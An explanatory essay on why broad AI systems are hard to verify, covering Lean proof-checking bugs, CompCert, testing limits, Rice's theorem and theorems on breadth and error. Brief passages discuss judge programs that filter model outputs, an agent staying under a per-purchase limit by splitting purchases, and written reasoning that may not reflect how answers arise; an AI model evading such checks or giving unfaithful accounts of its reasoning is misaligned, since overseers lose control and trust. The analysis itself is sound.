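A bug in the kernel can let a false proof through, as happened in July 2026. With AI assistance, Ramana Kumar produced a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) objected that independent checkers were a heavy burden for little benefit, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

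In a partial reply, Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in nanoda. The proof had passed a week-old version of nanoda, whose developers had already fixed their bug by the time anyone reported Lean's. An AI model from OpenAI then helped find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Independent checkers therefore help if people keep them up to date and the checkers don't share a fault.

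The axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, also need checking. If an author added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, the kernel would accept a one-line "proof" of it. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and for Alpöge's theorems the list contains only Lean's three standard ones. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes earlier work showing that ordinary set theory can be translated into this kind of logic, and that a version of the logic can be translated back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large sets. Someone who trusts Lean's logic is therefore assuming little more than most mathematicians already do.

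No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what people think it means, which makes this the hardest thing to check. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible Lean version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false.

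People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. If the author had typed "n = 4" instead of "n ≥ 3", Lean would accept a proof of only the case that Fermat settled in the seventeenth century.

In 2026, Claude put a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, running largely on its own for eleven days and generating 13 million lines. According to Anthropic, the only line of Lean that people wrote was the statement of the theorem, which was also the line they most needed to get right.

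Reading the statement isn't always so quick. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line because Mathlib already contains the definitions it needs. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. When Xena's post appeared in November 2026, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that the theorem had turned out to be provable, but an error in them could have made it easier to prove.

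A Lean file may also prove something other than the result people associate with it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 results came with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

### Reliable results from an unreliable producer

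Claude can also write poems and change flights, but nobody had to study those abilities before accepting the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's generality did not make the accepted results less reliable, because the volunteers verified each output rather than the system that produced it.

Suppose a model finds a valid proof only once in 100 attempts. The kernel rejects the other 99, so the model's mistakes waste time and computing power but don't lead anyone to accept a false theorem. A better model would succeed more often without making the accepted theorems more certain.

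A kernel does not make the model itself reliable. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts does so with or without a kernel, but without one, someone has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. OpenAI has retracted three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. More than half of the collection had no Lean code, so three retractions are too few to show that the unchecked papers contain more errors, but a kernel would catch this kind of error.

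### Programs that come with proofs

Software is the closest case outside mathematics, because programmers can sometimes write down exactly what a program should do. Most of the evidence so far comes from individual projects, which can't show how often AI-written proofs about software cover what users need.

De Moura describes a project in which a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1,024 megabytes, at any compression level, gives back the original. This is a worst-case guarantee that covers far more inputs than anyone could test.

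But the theorem is weaker than it may sound. A program that copied its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would also satisfy it, even though it would never make a file smaller. The theorem also doesn't require the program to open files compressed by other software or to handle damaged ones. Users still depend on testing or further proofs for these things.

Claude also wrote con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, so Lean needed a checker with its own proof of correctness. Breitner closely supervised Claude as it wrote both the program and the correctness proof, which shows that con-leche never accepts a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent.

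A checker that rejected everything would also meet that specification. This gap mattered in November, when the version of con-leche shipped with Lean declined to check the Riemann proof because it did not support one kind of definition. A newer version accepted the proof in about three minutes. Declining was the safe way to fail, but anyone with only the older version would have had to use another checker.

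The proof is also limited to con-leche's source code and doesn't cover the machine instructions that a computer runs. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the compiler, which translates the source code into those instructions, might still have bugs, as might the supporting software. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two versions rely on different compilers, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both. A verified compiler would remove part of this risk.

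Everyday applications are harder to specify. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes writing a complete blogging website in Lean. Test suites defined what the site had to do, and the developer proved only a few of its properties. The developer concluded that such an app can be "partly" correct by construction.

### Essays, diagnoses and purchases

Nobody can write a complete formal specification of a good essay. A program can check an essay's length and whether its quotations appear in their sources, but not whether the argument is fair or the writer has left out something important. A diagnosis is right or wrong depending on what is happening in the patient's body, but a program can compare it only with the recorded symptoms and test results.

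For a purchase, the customer can set a maximum price and a delivery date, and a program can block any order that breaks either limit. These checks are useful, especially if they run before the agent pays. But the agent could respect both limits and still buy a coat that doesn't suit the customer. More rules, like the pharmacy's table of dangerous drug pairs, would catch only the problems someone had thought of.

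Even in mathematics, some work has no complete specification. Mathematicians want to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the 17 million lines of Lean don't explain it. Rubinstein has used several AI models to help write a guide to the proof, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't prove any of them outright. The kernel can check a formal proof of each claim, but only readers can judge whether the guide explains them well.

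## Why breadth makes checking harder: inputs and specifications

Lean can check a proof from any source because its users have stated exactly what the proof must establish. People ask a general assistant for many things that nobody has precisely defined, and they phrase their requests in more ways than anyone could test. Both problems grow as a system becomes broader. A proof can sometimes cover all the inputs when there are too many to test, but a missing definition of success is harder to overcome.

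### Ten million forms and 10^470 prompts

Suppose a program processes a form with ten fields, each offering five choices. There are 5^10 ways to fill it in, or about 10 million. A computer checking 1,000 a second can test them all in under three hours.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 possible prompts of 100 tokens, or about 10^470. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, 10^100 prompts would remain, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

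Testers therefore have to try a sample. When a program treats many inputs alike, one test can cover all of them. ONCOCIN's rule checker, for instance, only had to distinguish the first cycle of treatment from every other cycle. Nobody knows how to sort prompts into groups that a model will treat alike, and GPT-5 sometimes failed close variants of instructions it had followed.

A failure rate measured on a random sample applies to inputs that arrive in the same proportions as the sample. To choose a representative sample, testers need to know what people will ask, and for a general system that keeps changing. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report*, the ten most common tasks made up only 19% of use on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and uses had become more varied since the previous report in January. More experienced users also attempted more valuable tasks, so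 the mix of tasks can change because people learn what the system can do.

PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because of school holidays, while personal use rose from 35% to 42% as an advertising campaign brought in new users. Suppose the assistant failed on 1% of coursework, 5% of personal requests and 2% of everything else. Its overall failure rate would have risen from 2.9% to 3.1% without any change to the model. That difference is small, but someone who asked only personal questions would have had a 5% failure rate throughout. If people start using the assistant for something that was not in the sample, the test gives no failure rate for that use.

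The system itself also changes. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers document every change to a model, its instructions or its tools, and retest whatever the change affects. A general agent has many tools, and changing one may affect many tasks.

### When testing takes a million years

Even when the distribution of use is settled, testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, argued this in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a tester would wait ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see it fail once. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

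Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each error as it is found, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required failure rate after 23 fixes, but the 23rd error alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

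Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version independently fails once in a million runs, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. For very reliable versions, confirming independence would take as long as testing the whole system.

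The argument has exceptions. If a system makes only one decision a month, and a computer can test ten decisions a second, the ten billion hours of testing take only 16 days. Testing can also establish more ordinary failure rates. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

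All of this applies to narrow systems too. Butler and Finelli's calculation applies in full to a flight controller, which does one job. Breadth also makes the results harder to judge. By the 3/p rule, showing that an assistant fails less than once in 1,000 requests takes about 3,000 successes in a row. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, that is 500 hours of work. Showing that it fails less than once in a million would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years for one full-time expert.

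### A proof that covers every program

A guarantee can sometimes cover a huge range of inputs. People could write an unlimited number of programs in the language C, and CompCert, a C compiler, has a computer-checked proof that covers all of them.

The proof uses induction, which a much simpler compiler can illustrate. Suppose the source language contains only numbers and additions, such as (2 + 3) + 4, and the machine keeps a pile of numbers. The compiler follows two rules:

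- For a number, write an instruction to put that number on the pile.
- For A + B, write the code for A, then the code for B, then "add", which replaces the top two numbers with their sum.

We want to prove that the code for any expression adds the expression's value to the top of the pile and leaves the rest of the pile alone. This is clearly true of a single number. If it is true of A and of B, it is also true of A + B, because their two values will be on top when "add" runs. Every expression consists of numbers joined by additions, so these two steps cover expressions of any length.

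In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy applies the same idea to real programs with CompCert, a compiler he developed that works in 14 stages. For each stage, Leroy proves that the programs before and after translation start in matching states, and that every step of the first corresponds to steps of the second that keep the states matching. The two programs therefore behave alike for as long as they run. Combining the proofs for all the stages gives a proof for the whole translation.

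The work on CompCert took about three person-years. The proof of correctness is more than five times as long as the code for the compiler's own methods. In a small set of tests, programs compiled by CompCert ran 7% to 12% slower than those compiled by GCC, a widely used compiler, at its ordinary settings.

In *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011) calls compilers "complicated programs with a simple specification". If compilation succeeds, the translated program must behave as the original prescribes. This rule defines correctness for every input, and every input is built from a limited set of constructs whose meanings combine in fixed ways. Prompts are also built from a limited set of tokens, but no rule derives the right reply from the meanings of their words.

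### Random programs and the verified stages

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with randomly generated programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 errors. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

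In CompCert, the researchers found six mistranslations in the first part of the compiler, which the proof did not cover at the time. They also found two errors that arose because the formal description of the processor's instructions left out a limit on the size of a number, though the next program in the chain caught both. But in the verified middle stages, they found no mistranslations of the kind they had found in every other compiler, even after six years of computing time.

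Regehr, a member of the team, later ran two million more random programs through newer versions of CompCert and found no mistranslations. This is modest evidence, since two million successes show only that the error rate is below about 1.5 per million, and GCC with its optimisations switched off made only one mistake on the same programs. Regehr's tests are more useful as a check on the proof's assumptions, such as the formal descriptions of C and of the processor.

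Those assumptions can still fail. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists what users have to trust, including those descriptions, some code outside the proof, and Coq, the program that checked the proof. Coq's developers have found about one critical bug in it a year, although Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers exploited one by accident.

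### Two hundred tasks, 19,900 pairs

CompCert accepts endless inputs but has only one task, while a general assistant has many tasks, each with its own standard of correctness. A translation of a contract is wrong if it leaves out a clause, whereas a summary of the same contract may be better without it. To check both tasks, a tester needs two standards and a way to tell which one applies when the user hasn't made that clear.

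Tasks can also interact. An agent might read email reliably and pay invoices reliably, yet pay a fake invoice that arrives by email. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, and 200 tasks form 19,900. At an hour per pair, a tester would need about a week of work for the ten tasks and about ten years for the 200. Some failures involve more than two parts, and 200 tasks form more than 1.3 million groups of three. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. A technician then carries out the wrong repair, even though no single component seems to have failed.

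Most of these combinations are probably harmless, and engineers can rule many of them out by design. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain, dividing software into modules with clearly defined roles lets engineers deny each module any access it does not need. A module that reads email but cannot make payments cannot pay a fake invoice unless it can get another module to pay it. But people often want a general agent because it can combine tasks, so strict separation makes it less useful.

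Many tasks have no written standard. El-Mhamdi and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". An editor may see at once that a condolence letter is too brisk but be unable to state a rule that would catch every brisk letter. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also report a conjecture that formally specifying many tasks would take more than a million lines of code. Developers often use machine learning for these tasks because a network can learn from examples when nobody can write the rules.

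For other tasks, people disagree about what the standard should be. Two moderators may understand a social media post and still disagree about whether to remove it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest specifying how to make such decisions instead, much as a legal system sets out who may sentence an offender and by what procedure. One project let donors, recipients and volunteers share control over a program that distributed donated food. An auditor can check that such a program followed the agreed procedure, but this doesn't show that the food went to the right people.

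A system that offers 200 tasks is much more likely than a narrow system to include some that nobody can specify. But a narrow system can also lack a specification. Content moderation is a single task without one, and Yang and colleagues note that for many compilers nobody had written down precisely when an optimisation was safe.

The lack of a stated standard is probably a stronger obstacle to guarantees than the number of inputs. CompCert shows that a proof can cover infinitely many inputs if one rule defines correctness, but no amount of computing can check an answer against a standard that nobody has stated. People can still test by judging a sample of letters or moderation decisions, but the results depend on who the judges are and how much they agree.

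### Rules that only forbid

When engineers cannot fully specify a task, they can still guarantee something about it with a partial specification, which forbids certain outcomes without defining success. A spending limit, for example, applies equally to an agent with ten tasks and one with 200. Added breadth therefore causes far fewer problems for partial specifications than for full ones.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to enforce such a rule. A second program, called a judge, checks each output before anyone receives it. If the output breaks the rule, the system replaces it with a harmless one prepared in advance. Nobody has to understand the model to guarantee that every output people receive obeys the rule, as long as the model always finishes and the judge works correctly.

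The guarantee covers only what the judge checks. A system that always returned the harmless reply would meet its specification and be useless, like a proof checker that rejects everything. CompCert has a similar gap, because its theorem applies only when compilation succeeds. Leroy wrote in a comment on Regehr's tests that they had revealed several cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error, all of which the theorem allowed.

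A partial specification can miss harm that builds up over several permitted actions, as well as harms that nobody foresaw. If the judge checks each purchase against a limit of £200, an agent can make ten purchases of £190. A limit on total spending would prevent this, but someone has to realise that it is needed. Melo and colleagues warn that a judge defined for a single output guarantees nothing about an agent that runs the same model in a loop.

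### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers argue that verifying general systems is impossible in principle, often citing Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never giving a forbidden output. No single method can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has such a property.

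Melo and colleagues explain why no perfect verifier can always give an answer. If one existed, we could write a program that runs a copy of the verifier on the program's own code. The program would give a forbidden output if the verifier returned "safe" and behave perfectly if it returned "unsafe", so the verifier would be wrong either way.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it's still possible to prove that a particular program has the property, as Leroy did for CompCert. A verifier can also get around this limit by sometimes answering "don't know". Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts already proved correct, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards.

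Real computers are also finite, so someone could in principle check every input to a network of fixed size, and Rice's theorem does not rule this out. The practical obstacle is the amount of work, since even 40 characters of text, at eight bits each, have about 10^96 possible versions.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues for a stronger conclusion, that safety certification and generality cannot both be maximised. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify a fixed, finite system as it is at one moment, but argues that a truly general system would keep rewriting itself, and that no method can always determine whether a safe version will produce another safe version. Developers could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety, but Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of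 generality, speed or exactness.

This definition of generality requires open-ended self-modification. An assistant that performed 200 tasks but never changed would count as narrow, so the result concerns self-modification rather than the range of tasks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws the more limited conclusion that results like Rice's make a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use unlikely, but do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Other theorems relate breadth to error directly.

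### Breadth is not the same as opacity

A system is opaque if people cannot tell from its inner workings why it behaves as it does. The broadest AI systems today are also opaque, so it is easy to blame breadth for problems that come from opacity. The two can occur separately:

| | People wrote the rules | Training produced the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | ONCOCIN, CompCert | ACAS Xu, KataGo |
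| Broad range | Cyc | General assistants and agents |

A narrow task doesn't make a network readable. Nobody can read the ACAS Xu networks as rules, even though each has only five inputs.

Current models can write out their reasoning, but this may not make them less opaque. Pan and colleagues warn that the text may not reflect the process that produced the answer, whereas an expert system produces its answers by applying its rules.

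A neural network trained to translate C into processor instructions would show the effect of opacity separately from that of breadth. It would have the same task as CompCert, with the same endless inputs and one-sentence specification. But Leroy's proof would not carry over, because it follows the compiler's code stage by stage and the network would have no such stages. The guarantee would be lost entirely because of the network's opacity.

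Engineers could still get a strong guarantee from an unverified compiler by checking each translation. Leroy describes a validator, a program that compares the original with the translation and approves the translation only if it can establish that the two behave alike. If the validator has been proved correct, combining it with an unverified compiler gives a guarantee as strong as CompCert's. The validator might reject some correct translations, but it would never approve a wrong one. People can't check a letter of condolence this way because they have no definition of a good letter, and they would need one even if they could read every rule in the program that wrote it.

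## Theorems about breadth and error

The lack of a written standard helps explain why guarantees for broad systems are rare, but it doesn't show that broader systems must make more mistakes. One conjecture and several theorems address that question more directly, but they define breadth differently, and the answer depends heavily on the definition.

### Certainty times scope

Floridi conjectures that every "sufficiently expressive" AI system satisfies

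certainty × scope ≤ k

where k is a fixed number between 0 and 1, the same for all systems. Certainty, as before, is one minus the highest probability of error on any single input. Scope is the Kolmogorov complexity of the set of possible inputs plus that of the set of possible outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million random coin tosses have a high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it.

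If the conjecture is true, any system with a scope larger than k must have some chance of error that no training or engineering can remove.

Floridi cites established results that suggest a trade-off, including Rice's theorem on the limits of verifying arbitrary programs, but offers no proof of one. In logic, drawing conclusions in a more expressive language may take exponentially long or be impossible to automate fully. In learning theory, a program that chooses among more possible rules needs more examples to choose well.

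A result from learning theory implies that developers can offset the effect of a wider choice of rules by supplying more training examples. Suppose a program picks any rule that fits all its training examples, and one of the available rules is correct. For 95% confidence that the chosen rule errs less than 1% of the time on similar inputs, about 990 examples are enough if there are 1,000 possible rules, and about 1,680 are enough if there are a million. Multiplying the number of rules by a thousand therefore raises this number of examples by only about 70%.

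### Where the formula fails

If a system is sure to make even one error, its certainty is zero, and so is the product, whatever the scope. The inequality therefore holds equally for a translator that gets one sentence wrong and one that gets every sentence wrong, so we cannot use it to tell whether errors become more common as scope grows.

Floridi's measure of scope also ranks some systems the wrong way round. It gives a warehouse program that accepts 10,000 randomly assigned ten-digit part numbers a wider scope than a chatbot that accepts any text of up to a million characters, because the warehouse program's set of inputs takes a longer description. A few lines of code can list every text the chatbot accepts, but any program that prints the part numbers has to contain most of their digits.

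The limit on k causes the most serious problem, because it seems to rule out even a perfect calculator. In *No Universal Hyperbola*, Immediato (2025) proves this for one standard version of Kolmogorov complexity, in which every description takes at least one bit. The inputs and outputs together then have a scope of at least 2. A perfect calculator has a certainty of 1, so the product of its certainty and scope is at least 2, but the conjecture requires that product to be below 1. Even a system with a certainty of one half would violate the limit.

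Immediato constructs a counterexample for the other standard version. One can choose a set of outputs with an arbitrarily long description, decide which output is correct for each input, and store the answers in a table. A program that looks up the answers is always right, and its scope can be arbitrarily large. The conjecture would still fail if k were a million, because one could choose a set with an even longer description.

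Floridi could reply that a lookup table is not "sufficiently expressive", since the phrase is meant to exclude trivial devices. Immediato argues that excluding such finite systems would also exclude the systems that motivated the conjecture. Floridi doesn't define the phrase precisely enough to settle this. But the table shows that a large scope, measured this way, doesn't by itself cause errors.

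Floridi credits Alberto Messina with finding mistakes in an earlier version of the formula and with suggesting Shannon's measure of information as a more practical way to measure scope. For equally likely inputs, Shannon's measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of inputs. The toy calculator with 400 problems would score about 8.6 bits, and a model that accepts any 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would score about 1,560 bits. That ranking matches the intuition better, but 8.6 is still far above 1, so the constant would also have to change.

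Floridi suspects the conjecture may be only an empirical regularity, but researchers would have to measure scope to observe one. In *Epistemic Trade-Off* (2025), Immediato points out that no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so engineers could not apply the inequality to a real system. Immediato also objects that the formula leaves out where people use a system and how they supervise it, although certainty and scope depend on both.

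The conjecture also conflates how likely a system is to err with what can be proved about its errors. Floridi describes certainty as a provable limit on errors, but the formula uses the actual probability of error. A broad system that never erred would therefore have a certainty of 1, even if nobody could prove that it never erred. It is still plausible that nobody can prove an open-ended assistant free of errors, but the inequality doesn't establish this.

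### Valid output and full coverage

Theorems about language generation prove a trade-off, but for a different kind of breadth: how much of the set of valid outputs a system can produce. A program that only invents street names lacks this kind of breadth if all its names end in "Road", and so does an assistant that handles 200 tasks but has only one stock answer for each.

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced the setting. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) describe it in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* as a contest between a generator and an adversary. A "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, and the generator knows a list of possible languages. The adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, eventually revealing every string. After each one, the generator produces a new string. It succeeds if all its strings are valid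 from some point on, even if it never works out which language the adversary picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can succeed for any such list.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) illustrates this with numbers instead of text. The list contains the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of that integer and every integer above it. If the adversary reveals 7, 12 and 9, the generator can safely produce 13, which belongs to every set that contains those three. If it always goes above the largest number so far, it never makes a mistake, but it also never produces the smaller numbers.

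Suppose we now require the generator to reach a point after which it can always produce every number in the target that it hasn't yet seen, and nothing outside the target. The adversary can defeat any generator as follows:

1. Reveal numbers from 7 upwards. The target might be the set that starts at 7, so the generator must at some point limit itself to numbers from 7 upwards.
2. When it does, reveal 6 and continue with numbers from 6 upwards, until the generator limits itself to that set.
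3. Do the same with 5, then 4, and so on.

If the generator never settles on one of these sets, it fails when that set is the target. If it settles every time, the adversary ends up revealing every whole number, so the target was the set of all whole numbers, and the generator has repeatedly left out infinitely many valid numbers.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove exactly which lists of languages allow full coverage without invalid output. Every language on the list must have a finite set of telltale examples that are not all found in any smaller listed language within it. The set of all whole numbers has no such examples, because any finite collection of numbers has a smallest member, and the set that starts there contains the whole collection. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of valid strings helps with some lists, but not with the list of all regular languages, a class of patterns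 far simpler than human language.

The trade-off requires an infinite list. If the list is finite, telltale examples always exist, because for each smaller language we can pick one string that it lacks. The generator can then cover the whole language after enough examples.

The trade-off also depends on the generator seeing only valid examples. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove a similar trade-off for randomly drawn examples and a large class of models, including those that predict one token at a time. But they also prove that the trade-off disappears if the generator also receives examples labelled as invalid. In the number game, the generator can then assume the target is all whole numbers until someone marks a number as invalid. If 6 is invalid and 7 is valid, the target must start at 7. If the target is all whole numbers, no number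 is ever marked invalid, so the generator never has to revise its assumption. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after a language model's initial training can serve the same purpose.

### Half the valid outputs, or less

Kleinberg and Wei studied how much coverage a generator can guarantee without invalid examples. Their earlier work showed that if the target's strings are ranked, for instance by importance, one generator can always cover at least half of the ranking in the long run, counting everything it has ever produced. A generator that produces one new string for each string revealed can't guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal the other half first. A generator that produced three strings per turn could cover three quarters.

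A model that covers half of the strings overall can still leave large gaps. For example, it might write well on most topics and hardly at all on one. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also required coverage within every sufficiently large stretch of the language. Under this requirement, the best possible guarantee ranges from zero to one half, depending on the list of languages.

When two or more features describe each string, such as its topic and style, one generator may not be able to achieve the best possible result for every target. Kleinberg and Wei construct a list of languages on which one generator can guarantee a quarter of a particular language, and another can guarantee half of each of the others. But a single generator's two guarantees can add up to at most one half, so if it guarantees a quarter of the particular language, it can guarantee no more than a quarter of each of the others.

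Only one of the languages in the theorem is the real target, and the generator's difficulty comes from uncertainty about which one. The theorem therefore differs from the similar popular claim that a system which must do more things does each of them less well. An assistant that translates and summarises can usually determine which of the two tasks its user wants.

### What declining to answer changes

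A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Kalavasis and colleagues cite a proof by Kalai and Vempala that calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur, must hallucinate at some minimum rate.

Suppose users ask an assistant for 1,000 people's birthdays, and it has learned 700 of them. For the other 300, it has no reason to prefer any date. If it has to name a date each time, it will get about 299 wrong. If it abstains on those 300, it makes no mistakes but answers only 70% of the questions. The errors therefore come from having to answer, not simply from taking questions about many people.

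Scoring can encourage such errors. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, guessing can only help. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

Abstention works only if the system can identify the questions it can't answer correctly. When Han and colleagues removed the images needed to answer science questions, the models they tested usually answered anyway.

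Floridi's definition of certainty also doesn't cover abstention. If refusals count as errors, an assistant that always declines one particular question has a certainty of zero, but if they count as correct, an assistant that declines everything has perfect certainty.

### Four instruments and one estimate

El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss Stein's paradox, a statistical argument for breadth. To illustrate it, suppose engineers measure how far off four unrelated instruments are, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit.

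The obvious estimate for each instrument is its own measurement. A joint method multiplies every measurement by

1 − (n − 2) / (sum of the squared measurements)

where n is the number of quantities. With measurements of 2, 2, −1 and 1, the squares add up to 10, so the multiplier is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

| Instrument | True error | Measured | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
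| Kitchen scale | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Clock | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Pressure gauge | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The squared errors total 2 for the separate estimates and 1.2 for the joint ones. If the engineers repeated the tests many times, the total would average 4 for the separate estimates and about 3.4 for the joint ones. The joint method has a lower expected total whatever the true values are, as long as there are at least three quantities.

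But the guarantee covers only the total error. In the table, the estimates for the scale and the clock became worse, so someone who cared only about the clock would have done better with the separate measurement. Learning many things together can therefore reduce the total error while increasing the error on a particular task.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give recommendation systems as a practical case, since the preferences of similar users help to predict what one user will like.

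### When a generalist matches every specialist

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves a more direct result about general and specialist models. A model can have zero excess loss only if it distinguishes all the situations that its training texts distinguish. Excess loss is how much worse the model's predictions are than the best possible predictions by someone who knew the full situation.

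Suppose one specialist predicts the colour of mushrooms and another predicts whether they are edible. The colour specialist can treat two white mushrooms as the same, even if one is deadly, and still predict colours perfectly, but it will predict edibility less accurately. A generalist trained on both tasks has to distinguish the two mushrooms.

Dalla Riva proves that a generalist with zero excess loss on an equal mixture of tasks also has zero excess loss on each task, and therefore matches every specialist on the specialist's own task. This holds because excess loss is never negative, so its average can be zero only if it is zero on every task.

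Real models don't reach zero average excess loss, and the conclusion weakens quickly as the average rises. An average of 0.01 over 100 tasks could mean a loss of 0.01 on every task, or a loss of 1 on one task and zero on the other 99. The theorem also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the distinctions it has learned, but doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a model. Even a model with zero excess loss can make errors, because some things remain unpredictable however much anyone knows.

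A model also needs enough capacity to distinguish all the situations it needs to. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) reports that one model trained on 26 Atari games predicted them less accurately than single-game models with the same number of parameters. However, making the joint model larger never hurt it, and training on many games kept it from overfitting to any one of them. Researchers call the loss from sharing a model across tasks "negative transfer." *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) attributes this loss to tasks that compete for a model's capacity or push its training in conflicting directions, and argues for building specialized systems in high-stakes fields.

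### What the no-free-lunch theorems leave open

Floridi also cites the no-free-lunch theorems of Wolpert and Macready, which show that no learning method beats all others across all possible tasks. Suppose a program has to predict "yes" or "no" for three cases it has never seen. There are eight possible sets of right answers. If the program predicts "yes" each time, it gets all three right for one set, two right for three sets, one right for three sets and none right for one set. That averages 1.5 out of 3, and so does any other set of predictions. If all eight sets are equally likely, no method does better on average than tossing a coin.

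Any method that learns successfully must therefore rely on some assumption about which answers are more likely. A translation program, for instance, relies on words keeping roughly the same meaning from one day to the next. This is equally true of narrow and broad systems.

The theorems don't imply that a system with 200 tasks must do worse on each than a system with only that task. They average over every conceivable task, and in most of those, past observations don't help predict future ones. The tasks people give an assistant are a tiny, unusual subset. Translating a contract and summarising it both require understanding the same sentences, so learning one may help with the other. Floridi allows for this by saying that generality reduces performance unless the learner has suitable assumptions built in.

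### From theorems to deployed assistants

None of these results proves that adding tasks to a deployed assistant must make it fail more often. The trade-off in language generation applies most directly to a model's initial training, when the data is mainly text to imitate. Developers later train the model on feedback that includes bad answers, and this kind of information removes the trade-off in theory. But the theory allows unlimited time and assumes that the generator will eventually receive every invalid string, labeled as invalid. Real feedback covers only a limited number of mistakes, so the theory can't be used to calculate a particular product's failure rate.

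Another of Dalla Riva's results, perhaps the one with the clearest practical use, concerns tasks outside the training data. If a model has learned to treat two situations as the same, and a new task depends on the difference, some excess loss is unavoidable, and no prompt can restore the distinction. This holds for both broad and narrow models. Broader training reduces the risk if it includes texts that reveal the difference.

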